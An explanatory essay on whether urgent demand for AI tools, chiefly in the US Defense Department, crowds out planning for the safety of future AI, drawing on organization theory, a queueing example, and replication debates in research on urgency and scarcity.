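# Urgent user demand and planning for the safety of future AI

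## What urgent demand and forward-looking safety planning are

Organizations that use AI have to think about both the systems their staff use or want now and the more capable ones that developers will probably offer later. Soldiers, clinicians, office workers and paying customers press for the systems they want now, but few people press for work on future ones, and that work may be neglected when everyone is busy. Researchers and auditors have studied parts of this problem in armies, hospitals, companies and AI laboratories, but rarely the whole problem.

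Suppose a headquarters in the middle of a campaign asks for a language model this month to help its analysts work through a backlog of intelligence reports. In the same month, a planning group asks what should be ready when models act for days unsupervised: who may start such a run, who can stop it, and which tests come first. The headquarters can justify its request with the unread reports, but the planning group has no incident to cite.

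Urgent demand and forward-looking safety planning both have real counterparts at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Kane and Chaudhry recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The planning group exists at least in law. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose first duty is to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

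### Definitions

*Urgent operational demand* is pressure from people doing the work, who want a tool they can use now. It differs from pressure created by a leader's order or a rival's progress, though all three often push in the same direction.

*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) sorts military adoption of AI into four routes. Project Maven, which began as a way to pick out objects in drone video, had senior sponsors and its own money, and it went from training algorithms to live use in under a year. That speed is stronger evidence of what the sponsors wanted than of what analysts wanted. In a Pacific exercise, a US soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with a second drone to improve targeting, with no directive or training for the tactic. Kreps classifies this as "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt tools without going through formal channels. More generally, shadow AI is staff use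 of AI tools without their organization's approval. The other two routes combine user demand with official approval: trials inside military exercises, and wartime updates such as those to Ukraine's Delta system, whose developers sent new features to units within days during the fighting.

Usage totals are a poor substitute for this kind of detail. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The total does not separate people who asked for the service from people whose commanders told them to try it.

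*Forward-looking safety planning* is work on the risks of AI capabilities that an institution does not yet have or use. Good examples from Section 1535 are guardrails to keep human decision-making in place and technical or policy controls that let people override an advanced system. The committee must also estimate the funding and infrastructure that adoption will need and assess what adversaries may do with AI, but those tasks are not safety planning. It could meet every quarter and work hard on them while doing hardly any safety planning.

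*Present-system checks* are the testing, validation and monitoring of the system that an institution is fielding now. One example is the months of security testing that ChatGPT underwent before it reached military users on August 31, 2026, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Section 1533 of the same defense law also requires such checks. By June 2027 the department must have a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses, and by January 2028 it must have assessed its major systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still confined to research and testing. The most powerful models may have few users at first, so the checks could miss the systems that a planning group would worry about.

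Checks on AI that is being built or used are different from planning for systems that do not exist yet, though both are called "safety". The two are easy to confuse because most of the evidence concerns checks. In October 2026, for example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making its AI systems trustworthy. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), 29 of the program's 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April 2026. This finding concerns the department's care for the AI it is building and using, so it is at best indirect evidence about planning for future systems.

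How well safety checks hold up under urgent demand is only weak evidence of how well planning for future AI does, unless the same people do both jobs. Planning is easier to neglect because it has no present victims, whereas a failed check can hurt somebody this week, so checks have defenders. That is a reason to expect planning to slip further if even checks slip. But checks also face direct pressure that planning doesn't, because they stand between a user and a tool. An impatient commander has a reason to attack the security review, but not a working group on the systems of 2029, which delays nothing he wants. The same people sometimes would do both jobs. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer lead both the move of AI into operational use and preparation for artificial general intelligence,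 meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### Three channels of displacement

*Displacement* is planning that would have been done, and was not, because urgent demand took its time, resources or authority.

Planning loses time and attention first, because that loss requires no formal decision. The Responsible AI program has a working council, for example, that held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including writing guidance for generative AI and contributing to government-wide resources on AI risk, had kept the responsible division from organizing meetings. Those priorities were themselves governance work, but the case still shows that a council can stop meeting for more than half a year without anyone abolishing it. The same could happen to the Futures Steering Committee. Its members include the vice chiefs of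 the armed services and several under secretaries, and Basumallik and colleagues expect that people with such full schedules may hand the work to subordinates with less power and narrower briefs. The law requires one meeting every three months, so depending on its start date, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027.

The second channel is staff, money and computing power. GAO found that the office overseeing Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Section 1535 provides no dedicated staff or budget for the Steering Committee, so it must draw on the department's existing resources and compete with urgent projects for the same people. At an AI developer, the scarce resource may be computing power, because chips being used to answer customers' questions cannot be used at the same time to run safety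 experiments on an unreleased model.

The third is authority. Institutions often allow exceptions to their rules in emergencies through a *waiver*, a formal decision to skip or postpone a required review. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, normally requires senior officials to approve a covered weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review where there is an "urgent military need". Under the 2026 law, the department must notify Congress within 30 days, giving the reason and the expected duration. A waiver removes a check on one weapon but doesn't displace any planning on its own. Planners can still learn from waivers how well their own rules will hold, because a safeguard written for a future system does little if it is waived whenever somebody pleads urgency. Some people are also involved in more than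 one channel. The Deputy Secretary, for example, both approves these waivers and co-chairs the Futures Steering Committee.

### The counterfactual test and the rival explanations

Urgent demand displaces planning only if the planning would have happened had demand been weaker. An institution can therefore have strong demand and little planning without any displacement. Suppose a planning team of ten loses four people in a year when requests from the field surge. If a budget cut would have removed three of them anyway, demand displaced one post, not four.

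The Steering Committee shows how hard the test is to apply. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material indicating whether the department had set it up by the April deadline. The law does not require the department to announce this, so the lack of public material may not be evidence of a delay. If the committee was late, one would still need to know whether it would have been on time in a year with less urgent demand, since Pentagon committees were late even before there was any AI to field.

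Four other explanations predict much the same outcome:

- Competition. An institution may rush because a rival is rushing, whatever its own staff are asking for. In that case planning should suffer even where users are indifferent.
- Orders from leaders. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If orders are the cause, planning should shrink soon after the order, and in units that requested nothing.
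- Budget cuts. Seven empty posts out of ten fit a hiring freeze as well as they fit diversion to urgent work. A freeze, though, would also hit offices that have nothing to do with AI.
- Disbelief. Leaders who doubt that models able to work alone for days will arrive see nothing to plan for. They would plan little in slack periods too.

These causes are hard to separate. A general who orders faster fielding may be passing on what his units have told him, in which case his order is a result of demand rather than a separate cause. Demand can even lead to planning. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Pentagon presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy. A department in a hurry to adopt AI therefore has some reason to fund that work.

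Critics who say institutions neglect the people they serve now for the sake of imagined futures owe the same kind of proof. Military staff, for example, went without ChatGPT during the months of security testing. Whether that was neglect depends on what the tool would have done for them in that time and on what problems the testers caught. Even if the delay was wasteful, it would not be evidence against planning for the future, because security testing checks a system that already exists.

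### Why timing matters

Displacement is more than a matter of scheduling if planning becomes harder when an institution puts it off. The best-known reason to think it does comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, whose *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). By then people have built routines, contracts and careers around the technology.

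Urgent demand takes time from people who might have planned for the safety of future AI. It also drives adoption, which entrenches AI systems sooner and makes late preparation harder.

Planning is possible even if nobody knows enough early on, as the first half of the dilemma holds, because people can choose paths they can later correct. Collingridge recommended this, and Genus and Stirling list his other remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment. None of these requires a forecast. For example, a hospital that keeps a second supplier and a working manual procedure has done some planning for AI it cannot yet describe.

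The dilemma is also less severe than its starkest wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews several decades of experience and finds that governments controlled many risks well enough. New technologies often do harm in ways regulators already understand, such as through known pollutants. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the plainest example of his dilemma, has a good safety record apart from Chernobyl, because operators built in layers of precaution without fully understanding how accidents might unfold. Regulators also let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Regulating late works if the damage in the meantime is reversible. But the article counts AI among its hard cases, which are loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people use them. Regulators tend to understand and control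 these risks poorly. The argument from timing is therefore stronger for AI than for most technologies, but it doesn't make late correction hopeless.

*Anticipatory governance* is one attempt to act on Collingridge's problem. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, which means thinking through plausible futures; engagement with the public; and integration, which brings people who study social consequences into the laboratories. Guston developed the idea around US nanotechnology policy. He answers critics who thought nanotechnology was too vague to govern and the public too uninformed to help. Those criticisms carry over to AI models that do not exist yet, although the public now knows far more about AI than it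 ever did about nanotechnology. A capacity takes time to build and decays when its members are always assigned to other work, so if urgent demand displaces planning for a year, the loss may be greater than that year's reports.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Hardly any research measures displacement directly. Formal models show that it can follow from stated assumptions, such as a fixed number of working hours, but cannot show that a given institution meets them. Experiments come closest to the counterfactual test, because the researcher sets the level of urgency and randomly assigns participants to it. But these experiments bear little resemblance to institutional planning, because they study people such as volunteers with a ten-minute deadline rather than a planning staff with a yearly budget.

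Audits and administrative records concern real institutions and are strong evidence of what happened, such as when meetings took place, which posts were empty and which waivers were granted. They are much weaker evidence of why it happened, because auditors often have to rely on what officials tell them. Auditors also tend to look where someone already suspects trouble. Studies of deployed tools, most of them from hospitals, can establish whether anyone tested a tool locally and kept monitoring it, so they are almost by design evidence about checks on present systems.

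Surveys can measure how common a practice is across hundreds of firms, but they are weak evidence of cause, because a firm with heavy demand and no planning may simply be short of money. The answers can also be hard to interpret, since a manager who reports having an AI risk plan may mean a rule about pasting client data into a chatbot. Case reports from AI developers are fewer and more partial, and often come from people who left in anger or from companies defending themselves. Yet a dated document reassigning named staff from a future-risk project to a product launch would be more direct evidence of displacement than any survey could provide. It would prove that displacement happens, but it wouldn't show how often.

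## Theories of why urgent work displaces planning

Organization theorists began explaining why daily work displaces planning decades before anyone was planning for AI. None of their theories is about AI safety, and most came from studies of ordinary companies or industrial accidents. The differences between the theories matter because they suggest different remedies. A team short of time needs more people or a different rule for setting priorities, but a firm that funds only what its customers ask for might not plan more even with twice the staff.

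### Routine and deadlines

The best-known theory is James March and Herbert Simon's claim, in *Organizations* (1958), that daily routine drives out planning. They called this a Gresham's law of planning, after the economic rule that bad money drives good money out of circulation. By routine they meant work for which people already have a procedure. They expected people with both routine and unstructured tasks to do the routine ones first, even when not especially short of time. Deadlines strengthen this tendency, and so does clear feedback, because people favor work when its goal is clear and they can see when it is done. An analyst's backlog of intelligence reports comes with deadlines and clear feedback, but a plan for supervising models that act alone for days has them only if a manager supplies them. The blogger Marc Abramowitz relays an everyday version of the law, in which people put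 off serious decisions until they have cleared their desks, which never happens.

Urgent work and routine work only partly overlap. A combat unit's request for a new kind of targeting tool, for example, may be urgent but unfamiliar to its reviewers. Simon (1993) accounted for such cases in *Strategy and organizational evolution* by blaming crises as well as everyday work for displacing planning, since both create deadlines that absorb managers' attention. Laboratory evidence supports the effect of deadlines. In one experiment, the Press Herald reported, 31 percent of volunteers chose a more urgent task that paid them less.

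Simon gave two reasons to doubt that a unit that only plans would solve this problem, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*. If the planners are good, managers keep asking for their advice, and the planners gradually return to work with short deadlines. If the organization isolates them to prevent this, the people who must carry out the plans neither understand nor accept them. The first problem seems especially relevant to AI, because the few people who can judge what a future model might do are also the people everyone wants to consult about the current one.

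### Near and distant returns

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on deadlines. He used "exploitation" to mean using and refining what an organization already knows how to do, and "exploration" to mean searching for and trying new things. The two compete for the same resources, but the returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time" and tend to appear further from the people who did the work. An organization therefore learns more quickly and clearly from exploitation than from exploration. Practice then improves the returns from a familiar activity, which encourages more of it. Even if nobody is careless or busy, an organization can become so skilled at an inferior activity that it doesn't take up a better one.

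March also showed by simulation how an organization can lose exploration through conformity. He gave 50 members beliefs about 30 features of the world. A shared code, meaning the organization's rules and received opinions, was updated to match the beliefs of members who were more often right than the code, while members learned from the code. Over 80 runs for each setting, the organization ended up with the most knowledge when the code changed quickly and the members learned slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who still disagree with it. If this holds for real institutions, a planning office staffed by people used to current operations could produce few new ideas even with enough time. March did not fit the model to data, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

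Safety planning fits March's scheme imperfectly. Its returns are as distant and uncertain as those of any exploration, but it affects risk differently. March thought competition could encourage exploration, because when many rivals compete and only first place is rewarded, a firm can gain from gambles that widen the spread of its results, even if they lower the average. Safety planning narrows the spread, because it is meant to prevent the worst outcomes. A crowded race for first place would therefore reward bold research but not safety planning. Firms would value planning again only where they mainly feared finishing last, for instance because one disaster could ruin them.

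March warned just as clearly against only exploring. Organizations that do this spend resources on experiments without getting much benefit, and end up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular competence. Critics who think institutions neglect present users can fairly cite him too.

### A worked example with one team and two kinds of job

A shortage of time can cause long delays in planning even if nobody is biased against it. Suppose a review team finishes one job a week on average. Some jobs are urgent, such as approving a tool that a unit wants now. Others are planning jobs, such as writing tests for the next generation of models, and these take up 10 percent of the team's capacity. Urgent jobs always go first, so if one arrives while the team is working on a planning job, the team sets the planning job aside and resumes it later.

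Let *u* be the share of capacity that urgent jobs take up. Assume that jobs arrive at random and that the time already spent on a job gives no clue to how much longer it will take, which is the assumption behind Real Statistics' *M/M/1 Queueing Model with preemptive priority queueing*. The mean time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is then

- 1/(1 − *u*) for urgent jobs
- 1/((1 − *u*)(1 − *u* − 0.1)) for planning jobs

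When urgent work rises from half the team's time (*u* = 0.5) to four-fifths (*u* = 0.8), the time to finish a planning job rises from 5 weeks to 50, while the time to finish an urgent job rises only from 2 weeks to 5. At the busier office, a new planning job has an average of nine weeks of work ahead of it, which makes ten with its own. Because new urgent jobs keep taking four-fifths of the team's time, each of those ten weeks of work takes five weeks on the calendar. At *u* = 0.9, the planning backlog grows without limit, though urgent jobs still get done in ten weeks. A commander who sees only his own requests would notice that the office is slow but not that it has stopped planning.

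*Ring-fencing* means reserving staff, money or computing power that urgent work may not take. If the team reserves 15 percent of its capacity for planning, planning jobs take 1/(0.15 − 0.10) = 20 weeks instead of 50. Urgent jobs now have 85 percent of the capacity and take 1/(0.85 − 0.80) = 20 weeks, up from 5. Protection has a price, and here the users pay it by waiting four times as long. Other arrangements at the same urgent load give different results:

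| Arrangement at *u* = 0.8 | Urgent jobs | Planning jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent jobs always first | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 15% of capacity reserved for planning | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| First come, first served | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Urgent jobs first, with a tenth more capacity | 3.3 weeks | 18 weeks |

The reserve does badly on these numbers because its staff sit idle whenever there is no planning job, even if urgent jobs are piling up. Taking jobs in order of arrival is better for both groups, and so is adding a tenth to the team's capacity. But the reserve protects planning from a surge in urgent requests. If those requests rose to 90 percent of the original capacity, taking jobs in order would make waits grow without limit for both groups. With the reserve, planning jobs would still be finished in 20 weeks, while the urgent backlog grew. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends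 on what the urgent jobs are for.

Putting urgent jobs first can be sensible. Virtamo points out in the lecture notes *Priority queues* that serving the shortest jobs first gives the lowest average wait, which is why people at a copying machine let through someone with a single page. If approvals are quick and planning jobs are long, the same logic favors doing approvals first. But that average gives a week's delay the same weight for every job, which soldiers and planners would dispute.

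The example covers only teams that do both kinds of work, and it leaves out managers, who would probably notice a 50-week delay and hire someone. Every planning job in it also gets finished eventually, but a late plan can be as bad as no plan if the model it was meant for arrives in week 30.

### The capability trap

The review team in the example always works at the same speed, but *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about organizations whose speed depends on the work they neglect. A *capability trap* is a cycle in which working harder on today's output reduces the improvement work that later output depends on. People under pressure skip maintenance and training, and output rises. Later their tools and skills decay and output falls, so managers apply more pressure.

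In a simplified model with made-up numbers, output equals capability multiplied by the share of time people spend on output, and capability gradually settles at the share of time left for improvement. A team that splits its time evenly between the two has a capability of 0.5 and an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an urgent request leads the team to spend 0.8 of its time on output, output first jumps to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, because capability hasn't changed yet. As capability sinks to 0.2, output drops to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, well below the original 0.25.

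The delay makes this hard to see from inside. If capability closes half the remaining gap each quarter, output is still 0.28 after one quarter and doesn't fall below the old level until the second, so superiors who judge a manager on the first quarter will think he chose well. Reversing course is also hard, because returning to an even split cuts output from 0.16 to 0.10 before it climbs back to 0.25, and an office with commanders waiting may not be able to accept that drop. Raising the share to 0.9 is tempting because it lifts output to 0.18 for a while, but output then falls to 0.09.

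In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), Repenning and Sterman report evidence for this kind of delay from one firm's attempt to improve two core processes. Success depended on how managers explained poor performance and on the lag between investing in improvement and seeing the reward. A manager who thinks his staff are slacking pushes them harder, and the quick rise in output seems to prove him right. One firm is weak evidence for a general law. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract, extends the idea to US health care, child abuse and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. The range is impressive but calls for caution, because it is easy to attribute a disaster to neglected maintenance after it has happened.

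For AI, the trap exists only where planning increases later output. A test suite for the next model might do so, if it lets reviewers approve that model in a week instead of three months. Planning that protects outsiders from harm might not, and an institution could drop it for years without reducing its own output. User pressure can also help. In the theory's arithmetic, a team that spends only 0.3 of its time on output produces 0.21 in the long run, so pressure to move to 0.5 would leave everyone better off. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a real institution spends too much or too little of its time on output.

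### Customers who control the money

Urgent work may displace planning for reasons other than a shortage of time. Bower and Christensen (1995) argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that customers have great power over what a company invests in. Before managers back a project, they ask whether customers want it, how big the market will be and whether it will be profitable. These are sensible questions, and the better managers are at asking them, the more closely their spending follows the wishes of existing customers.

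Christensen and Bower (1996) studied the world disk drive industry in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*. They found that leading firms failed to develop simpler technologies that were at first useful only in emerging markets, because money and internal support went to projects for powerful customers. These technologies improved faster than the main market's needs grew, and newcomers eventually used them to overtake the leaders.

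Like the disk drives that established makers neglected, planning for the risks of unreleased models has no customers asking for it. But those drives eventually made money for other firms, and the makers that had ignored them lost customers. It is much less clear that a newcomer could take an AI developer's customers by planning better for the models of 2029, so a developer that neglects such planning may never face the same pressure to change.

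Public institutions are a harder case because their users seldom pay. Christensen and Bower drew on resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations respond to whoever supplies what they need to survive. The Pentagon depends on Congress for this more than on any unit in the field. If the theory is right, the Pentagon may have little interest in the Futures Steering Committee, because Congress required the committee but didn't fund it.

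The theory of disruptive innovation has had many critics. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, questioned its use for prediction and its account of why some established firms succeed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reported that commentators had noted the theory was so widely accepted that hardly anyone questioned its predictive power. The same problem with prediction would arise for AI, because after an accident somebody will always find a plan that never got funding. A fair test would list the unfunded plans before any accident, including those that turn out not to have mattered.

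### Drift toward the safety boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how safety margins can shrink without anyone deciding to shrink them. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. People vary their methods from day to day, but managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort. These pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and toward unsafe performance.

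Safeguards that back each other up hide a system's drift toward an accident, because skipping one has no visible effect and people reasonably conclude that they can do without it. The danger of a shortcut then depends on which safeguards other people have already dropped, which nobody can see from their own job. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in ship design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each tried to save time or money in their own jobs, and together they had created the conditions for an accident that a single ordinary act could trigger. The same could happen in an AI office if testers shorten their tests because another team monitors the tool in use, and the monitors check less often because they trust the tests.

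Drift is mainly a theory about checks on present systems, but it also implies a role for planning. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to find the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. Testing can do that for a tool already in use, but for a model that doesn't exist yet, someone has to work out the danger signs in advance, or staff will start using the model without knowing where its boundary is. Rasmussen noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. The Pentagon's current strategy, by contrast, allows 30 days to field a new model. Rasmussen added that people who know where the boundary is can safely work closer to it, so good planning could give users more freedom.

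Two things weaken Rasmussen's theory as an account of urgent demand. He traced the pressure largely to managers and to an aggressive, competitive market, so the erosion of a safety check is as much evidence of competition as of user demand. He also drew on court reports of accidents, which omit organizations that felt the same pressures for years without drifting, or that drifted without an accident.

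### How to tell the theories apart

All these accounts predict too little planning while urgent demand is high, so we can't learn much about which one is right by studying an institution during a surge. Their predictions differ more about what happens when the surge ends.

| Account | If urgent requests fell by half | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine drives out planning | Planning recovers only if it has deadlines or clear goals, since routine work fills the gap | Plans with firm deadlines slip as often as plans without |
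| Near returns beat distant ones | Little changes, because skills and habits still favor current work | Planning keeps its share of resources for years with nothing to protect it |
| Priority queue | Planning jobs take about 3 weeks once the backlog clears | Planning is just as late in quiet months |
| Capability trap | Recovery is slow, because people must rebuild lost skills | Output stays high for years after improvement work stops |
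| Customer control | Nothing changes until someone with money wants planning | Firms keep funding plans that no customer or funder asks for |
| Drift | Erosion slows, but the lost margin does not return unaided | Checks hold for years under heavy pressure with no effort to maintain them |

Only the queue theory implies that planning is likely to recover quickly after a surge if nothing else changes. Records from one office before, during and after a surge would therefore test these theories better than a comparison of busy and quiet offices, which may differ in many other ways.

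Each theory fails under some conditions. Slack, meaning resources that current work doesn't need, lets an organization meet urgent demand without displacing planning, as the extra tenth of capacity nearly did in the queue. According to March, the ways organizations build up and use up slack are among their implicit choices between exploitation and exploration. But slack rarely lasts, because it looks like waste to anyone under the cost pressure Rasmussen described.

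Failure can also push an organization toward planning. March cites a line of theory in which organizations search for new methods when results fall below their target and stop searching when results are good enough. The capability trap implies that bad results instead lead to harder work and less improvement. Both probably happen. If Repenning and Sterman are right about how managers explain bad results, which one happens depends on whether managers blame the method or the staff.

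People who want a tool often have reason to favor caution, although most of the accounts treat them as a force against it. A clinician who will take the blame for a bad recommendation has good reason to ask for testing, as does a soldier who has to stand near an autonomous weapon. Where such users are powerful, customer control should lead to more safety work. But they will mostly ask about the current tool, and will care about later models only if they expect to be stuck with them, as a hospital might when it signs a ten-year contract.

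Planning can also have a deadline, like the Steering Committee's report due in January 2027. A due date removes one of the disadvantages that March and Simon identified, but it ensures only that a document gets written, not that much thought goes into it. In *Organizational Structures and Planning* (1967), Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became Secretary of Defense, argued that bureaucracies do too much "Cook's-tour planning", in which planners fix a route and milestones years ahead as if the future were known. For uncertain conditions he proposed "Lewis-and-Clark planning", in which planners keep options open and watch for signs that it is time to choose.

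On Schlesinger's view, an institution with no detailed plan for the AI of 2029 may have made a sound decision to wait, even if urgent work seems to have displaced its planning. But this kind of waiting requires someone to keep options open, decide which signs matter and watch for them. An institution that has really chosen to wait should be able to say what it is watching for and who is watching.

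## Experiments on urgency, scarcity and attention

According to most theories of displacement, people have some reason to do urgent work first, such as a clearer goal or a quicker reward. Researchers can remove those reasons in an experiment and see whether people still do the urgent work first.

### Urgency for its own sake

In five experiments reported in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) found that people tended to favor urgent tasks over important tasks with larger rewards, even when the experiments controlled for sensible reasons to do the urgent task first. For example, the important task may be harder and further from completion, the urgent task may bring a quicker and more certain reward, or a person may plan to do both in turn.

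*Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, describes an experiment in which volunteers chose between a task that paid three chocolates and had a 10-minute limit and one that paid five and had a 24-hour limit. The Press Herald reported that 31 percent chose the three-chocolate task. In a control group without the short limit, only 13.3 percent did. The difference is large, given that the short deadline offered nothing in return for the two lost chocolates, but more than two-thirds of the volunteers who faced it still chose the better-paid task.

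The effect weakened when the researchers drew people's attention to the payoffs as they chose. This suggests that an office could reduce the effect simply by requiring managers to write down what each job is worth before they assign staff to it. But Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the effect was stronger in people who felt busy, so the offices with the most urgent requests may also be the most prone to the mistake.

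Medical Xpress also described a second paper from the same Johns Hopkins researcher, on distant deadlines. People tend to assume a task with a far-off deadline is harder, so they procrastinate more and are more likely to give up. A due date is an obvious way to protect planning, but a single date a year away might make the work look more daunting, so several nearer dates would probably work better.

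Being busy can also help. Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016) found that people who miss a deadline finish the task sooner if they are busy. They attribute this to busy people feeling that they use their time well, which makes the missed deadline feel less like a failure. If a safety plan has missed a set deadline, a busy team might therefore finish it sooner than a less busy one.

Zhu and colleagues' five experiments warrant caution because they come from one team and involved small stakes. Another well-known set of findings about pressure and attention looked just as solid until the original researchers and others re-examined it.

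### Scarcity and borrowing from the future

In 2012 Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir proposed that people who have too little of anything, whether money or time, concentrate on the pressing need and neglect everything else, including their own future needs. Psychologists call this tunneling. If it also happens in institutions, an overloaded office would overlook planning even when it took little effort.

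The researchers tested the idea with games. In one, players fired blueberries from a slingshot at targets. "Poor" players had 30 shots, three for each level, and "rich" players had 150, or 15 for each level. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, but each borrowed shot took two from their total. A quiz game limited time instead of shots, giving poor players 15 seconds a round and rich players 50. Poor players borrowed much more, which lowered their scores.

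Most of these experiments were small; the blueberry game had only 68 players. After other researchers failed to reproduce the first experiment, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five with about 900 to 1,450 players in each (*An exercise in self-replication*, 2019). By their count, nine of the 13 original analyses held up, two showed a much weaker pattern and two failed.

| Result | 2012 | 2019 |
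|---|---|---|
| Share of budget borrowed, blueberry game (poor, rich) | 24%, 2% | 20%, 3% |
| Share of time borrowed, quiz (poor, rich) | 22%, 8% | 29%, 8% |
| Correlation between poor players' aiming time and later borrowing | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Rich players' gain from seeing the next question early, in standard deviations | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Score on an attention test after a word game (poor, rich) | 45, 53 | 44, 42 |

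The borrowing result has held up, but the evidence that narrowed attention causes the borrowing has not. In 2012 the poor players who aimed most carefully seemed to borrow most, which suggested that concentrating on the current level made them neglect later ones. That link disappeared in the larger sample. The preview experiment was meant to show that poor players were too absorbed to use helpful information about the next round, but in 2019 the previews hardly helped rich players either.

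*Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the borrowing, which is that poor players had more chances to borrow. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a level. In the original data, poor players ran out on 45 percent of levels and rich players on 2 percent. When they could borrow, poor players did so 69 percent of the time and rich players did so every time. Few rich players ever faced the choice, so that comparison is unreliable, but it doesn't suggest that poor players were more reckless.

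The poor players' apparent skill has a similar explanation. They earned more points per shot, which Shah and colleagues had taken as a sign of greater focus, but early shots on each level earned more because more targets were still standing. On average, the first shot earned 2.81 points and a rich player's fifteenth earned 0.69. On the first three shots, which both groups could take, the poor players aimed for longer but scored no better.

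The same researchers then ran a new version of the game with 174 players. This version resembles safety planning more closely than anything else in this literature. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure some future points against a drought that had a 50 percent chance of destroying them. Eight of the ten policies were worth buying and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor should have bought fewer of the good policies than the rich. The poor bought 4.74 on average, and the rich bought 4.92. The poor also bought fewer of the scams.

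This experiment has weaknesses. The researchers had planned for 200 players, and they dropped their preregistered statistical analysis. The sample could rule out only differences larger than about 0.37 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of scarcity. Even so, people with few resources seem quite willing to protect their future when offered a good way to do it.

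### The wider scarcity literature

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) looked beyond the games to other research on scarcity in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*. They started with 198 articles that cited the 2012 paper, narrowed them to those they could test online, and repeated one study from each of 20, using samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Four of the 20 gave statistically significant results. The effect was smaller than the original in 80 percent of cases and was in the opposite direction in 30 percent.

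A 2022 correction changed the often-quoted replication count from four out of 20 to four out of 17 published effects. O'Donnell and colleagues withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original study's, and acknowledged that two of the original results had been null. The dispute continued in 2023, when Shah and several colleagues objected in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* and the auditors defended their work in *Reply to Shah et al. & Lynch et al*.

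In three of the four successes, researchers made people feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. Claims that a feeling of scarcity lowers mental ability did much worse, and a large later experiment also counts against them. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* tested whether reading about scarcity harms concentration and found no such effect. It suggests that worry about money may cause the harm in studies that do find it. If so, those findings may not apply to officials who are short only of time. *The Psychology of Poverty* (Haushofer and Salicath, 2023) reviews the research on scarcity, stress and decisions and calls the evidence "relatively weak".

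Full schedules are therefore a better supported explanation for displacement than a special mindset among the overworked. An office with no spare capacity has to decide almost every week whether to take time from next year's work, far more often than an office with slack. Even if both decided equally wisely each time, the first would end up with less planning. If the schedule is the cause, training busy managers to think about the future would do little good, and they would instead need more capacity or fewer requests.

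### People in a hurry

Hurry can have large effects even if scarcity in general does not. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students at Princeton to give a short talk in another building, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The share who stopped to help was 63 percent among students with time to spare, 45 percent among those who were on time but had to go straight over, and 10 percent among those who were already late.

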